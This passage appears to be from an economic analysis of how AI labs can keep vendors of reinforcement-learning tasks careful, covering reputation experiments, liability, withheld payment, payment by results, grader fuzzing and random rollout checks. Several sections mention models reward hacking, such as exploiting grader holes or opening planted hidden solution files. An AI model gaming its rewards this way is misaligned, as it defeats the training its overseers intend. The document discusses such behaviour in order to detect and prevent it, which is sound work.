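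The experiment had 288 participants, mostly students, in groups of four buyers and four sellers who traded for 30 periods. In each period, a buyer could choose a safe product or trust a seller to deliver a better one. The seller then decided whether to deliver high quality, which was worth 25 points more to the buyer and cost the seller 25 points more. Everyone could see each seller's full history of quality choices. Buyers chose their seller in half of the groups, and the computer assigned one at random in the rest. Sellers set their own prices in some groups, while in others the price was fixed at 55 points.

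| How buyers got their seller | Price | Buyers who trusted the seller | Trusted sellers who delivered high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Set by sellers | 36% | 60% |
| Random assignment | Fixed | 51% | 73% |
| Buyer's choice | Set by sellers | 85% | 80% |
| Buyer's choice | Fixed | 90% | 94% |

Letting buyers choose their seller helped a great deal, because sellers with bad records lost customers. Price competition undid part of the benefit. When buyers could choose and sellers set prices, 85% of purchases went to the cheapest seller but only 58% to the one with the best record. In this setting, sellers who delivered high quality charged slightly less on average (42.4 points) than those who delivered low quality (44.4), so the premium that Klein and Leffler consider necessary didn't develop.

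Buyers may have had good reason to prefer low prices. They earned 21% less when the price was fixed, even though quality was higher, because most of the benefit went to the sellers. A low price also limits the loss from a bad purchase. But a lab that buys from the cheapest vendor takes a bigger risk than the student buyers did, because a bad task can cause losses far larger than its price.

Reputation worked well until the last two periods. With free choice and a fixed price, quality was 100% in almost every period of the second half. It began to fall in the second-to-last period and collapsed in the last, as one would expect when sellers have little or no future business to lose. But these buyers learned the quality immediately and with certainty, which corresponds to the first row of the margin table. The experiment shows how reputation works for an experience good, so it can't show that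 reputation would work when buyers rarely discover a defect.

The experiment in *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2013) came closer to that situation. Customers had either a minor or a major problem and didn't know which. They could see afterwards whether a treatment had been sufficient, but not whether the seller had overcharged them. Both undertreatment and overcharging were significantly more common when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed. Sellers who had undertreated customers offered lower prices in later periods, and early in the game customers returned to them more often than under fixed prices.

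Giving customers more information about sellers didn't reliably help. In some groups, customers saw only their own history with each seller, while in others they saw everyone's. Under price competition, overcharging was significantly more common when all histories were public. Mimra and colleagues suggest that public information made price competition fiercer, which left sellers with less profit to protect. The difference between free and fixed prices was about twice as large as in a version of the experience goods experiment.

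There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Mimra and colleagues describe a field experiment by Schneider, who took a car with known defects to garages. Schneider gave a nearby address and claimed to be looking for a regular mechanic on some visits, and mentioned moving away soon on others. Unnecessary and insufficient repairs were both widespread, and the prospect of repeat business made no detectable difference. The large credence goods experiment by Dulleck and colleagues also found that reputation had only a weak effect. An AI lab is a better-informed customer than a car owner, so these results may understate how well reputation could work in the market for training tasks.

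### How well reputation could work for training tasks

Labs and task vendors differ from students and mechanics in several ways that should make reputation more effective. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, describes a market with few buyers and large contracts, in which labs choose vendors by their effect on research rather than through formal purchasing procedures. A vendor with one to three customers could lose much of its revenue if one left.

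Having few buyers helps most if they talk to each other. Suppose four labs buy the same task and each has an independent 20% chance of tracing careless work to the vendor. If they share what they find and all stop buying when any one of them traces such work, the vendor has a 59% chance of losing its whole business. The necessary margin on that task, summed over the four sales, falls from $284 to about $162. But labs have reasons to stay silent. *Minding the Data Quality Gap* argues that labs treat their methods of evaluating data as a competitive advantage, and that revealing these methods would expose their research plans. Even within one lab, news may not spread if each team negotiates its own contracts, so a vendor that loses one team as a customer could keep selling to another.

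A small number of large buyers can also push prices down, which shrinks the margin that makes vendors careful. Mercor keeps about a third of its revenue after direct costs. On a $1,500 task, that would be $500, which is enough to keep a vendor careful if the lab traces at least 9% of careless deliveries after four quarters. The $500 is a generous estimate, since the vendor also has to pay for offices, sales and management. A lab that bargains the margin down to $100 would need to trace more than 9% and do so faster, because with a four-quarter lag the margin must be at least $137 even if the lab traces every careless delivery.

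Repeat orders are the strongest argument for reputation, provided that vendors expect the orders to grow. Wing VC estimated that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars a year on environments for coding and computer use, and expected its spending on environments to grow three to five times into 2026. Such growth can't last, but much slower growth would still matter. If a vendor expects a lab's orders to increase by 4% every quarter indefinitely, the necessary margin at a tracing probability of 2% and a four-quarter lag falls from $1,941 to about $400. A vendor that expects lasting growth therefore has good reason to protect its name, while one selling the same tasks to the same lab has almost none if it expects models to make it redundant next year.

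Labs can organize their buying to make repeat orders more valuable. Taylor and Wiggins (1997) compare two systems that manufacturers use. In one, many suppliers bid for large orders and the buyer inspects the goods. In the other, the buyer places small orders with a few long-term suppliers and doesn't inspect. Inspections make the bidding in the first system safe, and long relationships make inspections unnecessary in the second. A lab that makes many vendors compete on price but can't inspect their work well has neither safeguard.

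Smaller, more frequent orders reduce the necessary margin only if the lab's chance of tracing each careless delivery doesn't fall too far. If a vendor delivers monthly instead of quarterly and the lab still traces 20% of careless deliveries after a year, the margin falls from $284 to about $187. But a smaller delivery contains fewer defects for the lab to find. If the chance of tracing each careless monthly delivery falls to about 7%, which adds up to 20% over a quarter, the margin is about $298, slightly higher than with quarterly deliveries.

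Readable code is a good reason to trust vendors, but only for some defects. When a programmer at the lab can find a flaw by reading the grader soon after delivery, the tracing probability is close to 100% and a margin of about $32 is enough. AI models that read graders should extend this to more flaws. Even so, vendors don't always avoid obvious faults. Wright, who has examined thousands of rollouts over five years, still finds that broken environments are very common. Some come from vendors who are only pitching to a lab and have no orders to lose yet. When a language model applies a rubric, there is little code to read, and the necessary margin may be closer to those at the bottom of the table.

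Professional pride is the only safeguard that works even when the lab traces no defects to the vendor. Klein and Leffler leave it out, but it is easy to add to their formula. If a vendor would give up $200 per task to do the job properly, it gains only $400 from carelessness instead of $600, and every margin in the table falls by a third. If it would give up $600, it will be careful without any threat. The founder whose revenue was limited by quality control may be careful out of pride, or may expect the lab to notice bad work.

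The people who do the work must also take pride in it, however. Vendors often pay contributors by the task, which rewards speed, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that motivating contractors takes effort beyond paying them. Pride is also a disadvantage when buyers look at the price first. With the costs above, a careless vendor can charge $500 less per task than a proud one and still earn $100 more on each.

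## Warranties, withheld payment and audits

A lab that doesn't want to rely on a vendor's pride or reputation can write protection into the contract. For example, the vendor can guarantee its graders, or the lab can withhold part of the price until it has inspected them. The best evidence on guarantees comes from the credence goods experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, who compared liability with three other safeguards.

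### Liability in the laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues had 936 students trade for 16 periods in groups of four buyers and four sellers. In each period, a buyer had a minor or a major problem with equal probability, and only the seller knew which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and cured only the minor problem, while an expensive one cost 6 points and cured either. A cure was worth 10 points to the buyer. Anyone who didn't trade received 1.6 points.

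The 16 conditions combined four features, each present or absent. Under liability, the software prevented sellers from giving an insufficient treatment. Under verifiability, sellers could charge only for the treatment they gave. With reputation, buyers could recognize sellers they had dealt with before, and with competition, they could choose among all four sellers. The table gives the efficiency of each condition, which is the share of possible gains from trade that participants achieved.

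| Rule for sellers | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

With no safeguards, sellers undertreated 53% of the buyers who had a major problem. Each time, the seller spent 2 points on a treatment that was worth nothing, which left the buyer and seller together 5.2 points worse off than if they hadn't traded. An honest trade gained them only 2.8 points on average.

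Competition alone increased trade but not efficiency. The share of buyers who traded rose from 45% to 73%, but undertreatment also rose, to 73%. With reputation alone, buyers trusted sellers more and 63% of them traded, but undertreatment stayed at 56%. Efficiency rose from 18% to 27%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Verifiability worked less well than liability, although in theory it should have worked equally well. A seller who charges 6 points for the cheap treatment and 10 for the expensive one earns 4 points on either, and so has no reason to give the wrong one. But only about 4% of the price pairs sellers chose made the two treatments equally profitable. The most common prices were 6 and 8, which earned the seller 4 points on the cheap treatment and 2 on the expensive one. Sellers undertreated 60% of the buyers with a major problem.

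Liability raised the average price from 7.1 to 7.8 points, but it doubled buyers' average profit, from 1.0 to 2.1. When sellers with liability also had to compete, the price fell to 5.4 and they earned less than the 1.6 points they would have received for staying out. A lab that demands a strong guarantee and bargains hard over the price could drive careful vendors away in the same way.

A task vendor has much the same temptation to undertreat as the students did, because it saves money by doing less work and the buyer can't see this when paying. The counterpart to verifiability is a reliable record of how many hours an expert spent on review. The experiment gives little reason to expect much from such a record alone, because a buyer can know exactly what the seller did without knowing whether it was enough.

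The 84% figure for liability is harder to apply to purchased tasks. The experiment's software removed the option to undertreat, so nobody had to prove anything. A real vendor can promise a sound grader and still deliver a bad one, and the lab then has to find the flaw and win the dispute. The students also learned their payoff after every period, so buyers always noticed undertreatment, and sellers diagnosed the problem perfectly at no cost. A lab may never notice a bad grader, and the vendor may not know about it either. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of a perfectly enforced guarantee, which is probably more than a contract clause can achieve.

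### Field studies of fraud

Professional sellers don't seem to be more honest than students. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a laboratory experiment in which car mechanics were more likely to supply unnecessary repairs than the other participants. They also review field studies of what makes fraud more or less common.

Sellers cheat more when someone other than the customer is paying. Austrian computer repair shops charged about €70 on average for a repair, but over 80% more if the customer mentioned that an insurer would cover the bill. In Athens, 37% of taxi passengers who said they would be reimbursed paid too much, compared with 20% of the others. A lab researcher with a budget to use up is in a similar position to the insured customer, and a vendor may well know about the budget.

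Evidence on whether competition reduces cheating is mixed. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that *What drives fraud in a credence goods market?*, by Rasch and Waibel, used undercover visits to German garages and found that those with more competitors within ten kilometres were significantly less likely to cheat. But when a healthy patient visited Swiss dentists, the number of other dentists nearby made no difference.

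The patient told some of these dentists that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website and was waiting for another dentist's opinion. Those dentists recommended unnecessary treatment 27% of the time, compared with 29% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. A dentist contradicted by the second opinion would have lost at most one patient. A lab's inspection of a vendor's work probably won't deter carelessness unless money depends on the result.

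These studies mostly varied what the customer knew, who paid and which other sellers were available, so the case for liability still depends largely on laboratory experiments.

### A warranty against provable defects

To claim under a warranty, the lab must prove that a task is defective. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which describes a way to generate computer-use tasks, sets out five conditions that would suit a contract. Two setup programs must run without errors, the grader must give full marks to the reference solution and none to the untouched starting state, and the grader's code must contain none of a list of forbidden patterns. The vendor and the lab can both rerun these checks and will get the same result. But the grader for the calendar library, with its single new test, could pass all five, so a warranty limited to them wouldn't cover accepted errors.

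The lab can prove that a grader accepts a wrong answer by running that answer through it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) confirms exploits in SWE-bench Verified this way, while other audits rely on the opinion of a person or a language model. It cites a language model that was right only 55.4% of the time at recognizing malicious patches, which would be poor evidence in a dispute. A vendor can check the lab's claim by rerunning the wrong answer on its own copy of the grader, and the lab doesn't have to reveal its training recipe.

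A vendor can't sensibly promise that a test-based grader accepts no wrong answers, because a program can pass any finite set of tests by recognizing each input and returning the expected output. The warranty therefore has to specify how the wrong answers it covers are produced, for instance in 10,000 attempts by a named model that sees only the prompt.

The warranty also needs a time limit. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer point out that a repaired car may run when the customer collects it and show the old symptoms a few weeks later. A longer guarantee would cover this, but in that time the car may break down for other reasons, and the driver may take less care of it. A long warranty is easier to justify for a grader, because a grader doesn't wear out and a lab that keeps an untouched copy of the delivery can show that a hole found after 13 months was there from the start.

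The damage a hole causes also depends on the training recipe. Dulleck and colleagues mention a general obstacle to strict liability, which is that the outcome often depends on the buyer's behaviour as well as on the seller's quality. Russell Cooper and Thomas Ross analysed this problem in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (1985). The buyer has no reason to be careful under a full warranty, and the seller has no reason to be careful without a warranty, which helps to explain why many warranties cover only part of a loss.

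Suppose a flawed delivery costs the lab $1 million, or $500,000 if the lab spends $10,000 reading rollouts during training. A careful review costs the vendor $100,000 and reduces the chance of a flaw from 40% to 10%. Both precautions are worth taking. If the warranty covers the whole loss, the lab won't read rollouts. If it covers half, a review saves the vendor only 0.3 × $250,000, or $75,000, so the vendor will skip it. Both sides take care only if the warranty covers between two thirds and 80% of the loss. If reading rollouts cost $20,000, it would still be worthwhile, but no division of the loss would lead both sides to take care.

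The lab can avoid this problem by asking the vendor for a fixed payment for each proven hole, regardless of the damage it did. The lab still bears the damage, so it still has a reason to watch the training run. But a small vendor may not have the money when the lab makes a claim, so withholding payment in advance is more secure for the lab.

### Holding back part of the price

Suppose the lab withholds part of the price of each task and keeps that money if it traces careless work to the vendor. As in the earlier examples, carelessness saves the vendor $600 per task, and the lab traces it 20% of the time. A careless vendor then loses 20% of the withheld money on average, so the lab must withhold at least $600/0.2, or $3,000 per task, to cancel the saving.

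Few tasks sell for that much. On a $1,500 task, the lab can withhold at most $1,500, which deters carelessness only if the lab traces at least 40% of it. The lab could ask the vendor to deposit the missing $1,500 for each task. On an order of 500 tasks, the vendor would then need $750,000 on top of the cost of building the tasks, before it received any money, and few small firms could manage this. A vendor that expects profitable future orders has more to lose, so it would need a smaller deposit.

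Delay further raises the amount the lab must withhold. If the lab releases the money after a year, and the vendor values a dollar next quarter at 95 cents today, that amount is about $3,680. A careful vendor gets this back, but the wait costs it about $680 per task unless the lab pays interest.

Mistaken accusations are expensive too. If the lab wrongly blames 5% of careful deliveries, being careful reduces the vendor's risk of being blamed by only 15 percentage points, and the lab must withhold $4,000. A careful vendor would then lose an average of $200 per task and would have to charge for it. The lab would also profit from every accusation, which would tempt it to make false ones. An outside arbitrator could reduce that temptation. If the lab's evidence is a wrong answer that the vendor's own grader accepts, the arbitrator could check it in minutes.

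### Paying for measured improvement

A lab could avoid arguments about defects by paying for results. In *INOD Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, Innodata, which supplies training data, describes a step in this direction. Its customers increasingly ask it to diagnose a model's weaknesses and show that new data will help. Innodata fine-tunes the customer's model or a similar one on the data, and expands the dataset only if the results improve. It doesn't say on the call that the customer's payment depends on the size of the improvement.

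Payment by result requires the lab to distinguish the effect of a batch from chance. Suppose a careful batch of 500 tasks raises the model's score by one point, a careless batch raises it by half a point, and the lab pays a bonus if it measures a gain of at least 0.75 points. The lab trains three times with the batch and three times without it, and the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point. The careful batch then earns the bonus 62% of the time and the careless one 38% of the time. Since care raises the vendor's chance of a bonus by 24 percentage points, the bonus must be at least $300,000/0.24, or about $1.25 million, to cover the $300,000 extra cost of care. This comes to about $2,500 per task.

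With twelve runs of each kind, the chances are 73% and 27%, and a bonus of about $1,300 per task is enough. But those 24 runs would cost about $26 million, based on the computing costs assumed for the failed run with five vendors. The lab could spend less by using a much smaller model, as long as the batch affects it in the same way as the larger one.

One clear advantage of payment by result is that it doesn't penalize the vendor for harmless defects. In the study by Zhang, leaky tests barely affected accuracy on new problems, so a lab that cares only about that accuracy should be willing to pay nearly as much for tasks with leaky tests as for sound ones. But the vendor will care only about the chosen measure, and can build tasks that resemble the evaluation. A short trial may also end before the model has learned to exploit a defect.

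A vendor that diagnoses the weakness in a lab's model also has to recover the cost of the diagnosis. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an economic model in which customers take an expert's diagnosis to a discounter, who can charge less because the discounter diagnoses nothing. A lab could likewise take one vendor's advice and order the recommended tasks from another. The first vendor can charge a separate fee for the diagnosis, but the lab then has to judge whether it was careful.

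### Testing graders before training

These terms all work better if the lab catches more careless work, and automatic tests can catch some of it before training begins. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested graders by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs. Ray wrote faulty graders for arithmetic, short Python programs and tool calls (requests for another program to do something, such as schedule a meeting), and paired each with a stricter grader that marked the same answers.

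The faulty graders accepted 83% of the wrong answers in arithmetic, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. The stricter graders accepted none. A few changes often accounted for most of the improvement. The original arithmetic grader accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers because it took the first number anywhere in the text as the answer. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 28, and comparing numbers more exactly removed the rest. The original Python grader accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. Ray cut this to 26 by stopping the grader from counting printed text as a result, then to zero by adding hidden tests.

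An automatic search given only the rewards also found the holes. It needed at most two attempts in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials, and never more than four. But Ray had put these holes into the graders, and the search chose from a fixed pool of prepared answers. The results therefore don't show how many purchased graders have holes or how fast a real model would find them.

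Ray also tried three existing open-source checkers, and the results are easy to misread. Math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the right number but didn't present it as the final result, so whether accepting them was an error depends on what the task asks for. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the full set of 100 answers, compared with 90 for math-verify. A third, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it couldn't read any of them. A contract that rewards vendors only for low rates of accepted errors would encourage graders that reject correct work.

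Ray's tests need no graphics processors, so they are cheap to run on every delivery. Suppose fuzzing exposes 40% of careless deliveries, and the lab would later trace 20% of the rest. The lab then catches 52% of careless deliveries, and the amount it has to withhold falls from $3,000 to about $1,150, which is less than the price of a $1,500 task. A vendor that knows which inputs the lab will use may fix only the holes those inputs expose, so the lab should keep some of its tests secret.

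A lab can estimate how good its inspection is by planting known flaws in a delivery. If it plants 20 and its reviewers find 12, they probably find about 60% of flaws. If they also find nine real flaws, the delivery probably contained about 15, of which about six remain. These estimates are too optimistic if the planted flaws are easier to find than the real ones.

A lab can also plant a loophole to detect cheating. Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, wrap an ordinary environment in software that contains a known temptation, such as a hidden file with the solution, and flag every attempt in which the model opens it, so nobody has to judge whether the model cheated. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the idea to tasks that a model performs by typing commands. If a model in training starts opening such files, the lab has good reason to read more rollouts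 from its purchased tasks, although the flags don't show which task led to the behavior.

A lab that inspects environments before training will still find more faults later. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a training run with rewards for groups of models, describes audits before the launch and another 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Several faults were in public collections. One collection revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another contained tasks with no problem statement. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on another model, describes how its developers wrote blocking rules after watching the model cheat and excluded confirmed cases from training. A lab that withholds money should therefore keep some of it until after a training run, since many of these faults would appear only after a payment due on delivery had been made.

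### Random checks as a term of sale

Once training has begun, the lab can have experts read a random sample of rewarded rollouts for errors that the scores don't reveal. The contract would have to state how many tasks the lab checks, who reads the rollouts, and how many flaws it takes for the vendor to lose the withheld payment.

Suppose again that a careless vendor leaves a hole in 20% of its graders and a careful one in 2%. For each task in the sample, an expert reads ten rewarded rollouts. If the model uses the hole in 7% of rewarded rollouts, reading ten will expose it about half the time. Each check therefore has a 10% chance of finding a flaw if the vendor is careless and a 1% chance if it is careful. The table applies this to a delivery of 500 tasks, assuming carelessness saves the vendor $600 per task.

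| Tasks checked | Flaws that cost the vendor its withheld payment | Careless vendor loses it | Careful vendor loses it | Least amount to withhold per task | Careful vendor's average loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (1%) | one | 41% | 5% | $1,664 | $82 |
| 20 (4%) | one | 88% | 18% | $862 | $157 |
| 20 (4%) | two | 61% | 2% | $1,015 | $17 |

Checking 4% of the tasks instead of 1% almost halves the amount to withhold, to well below the price of a $1,500 task. But if a single flaw is enough to forfeit the withheld money, nearly one careful vendor in five loses it. Requiring two flaws raises the amount slightly but reduces a careful vendor's average loss from $157 to $17. A careful vendor should much prefer the two-flaw rule, and so should the lab, because vendors will add expected losses to their prices.

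Twenty checks of ten rollouts each take about 30 hours at nine minutes per rollout. Even at the $400 an hour offered to lawyers, this costs $12,000, or $24 for each of the 500 tasks. For common flaws, random checks with money at stake cost less than almost any other way of keeping a vendor careful.

Reading a few rollouts per task does almost nothing to catch rare flaws. If only one rewarded rollout in 10,000 exploits the flaw, reading ten has a 0.1% chance of exposing it. Checking 20 tasks would then catch a careless vendor about 0.4% of the time, and the lab would have to withhold roughly $167,000 per task. Reading rollouts late in training helps if the exploit has spread by then. If it stays rare, the lab would do better to read the grader's code.

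### Terms that labs are known to use

No public document shows a lab using a quality warranty, withheld payment or payment by results with a task vendor. Barber and Denain mention none of these terms in their account of the trade. OpenAI's published data protection terms require suppliers to keep its data confidential and restrict how they process it, but don't cover task quality. Private contracts may well include quality warranties, since these are used in ordinary purchasing. PNC, an American bank, requires its sellers to promise that their products and services are "free from material defects".

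In the neighbouring market for training data, Innodata warns investors in its February 2026 annual report (copy on Boardroom Alpha) that customers may terminate most contracts in its data division at will. Such a customer can punish bad work by leaving, but that threat disciplines vendors only as well as reputation does. Labs can also build the tasks themselves or pay independent firms to certify graders, but a lab's own staff can be careless too, and a certifier's care is as hard to observe as a vendor's.
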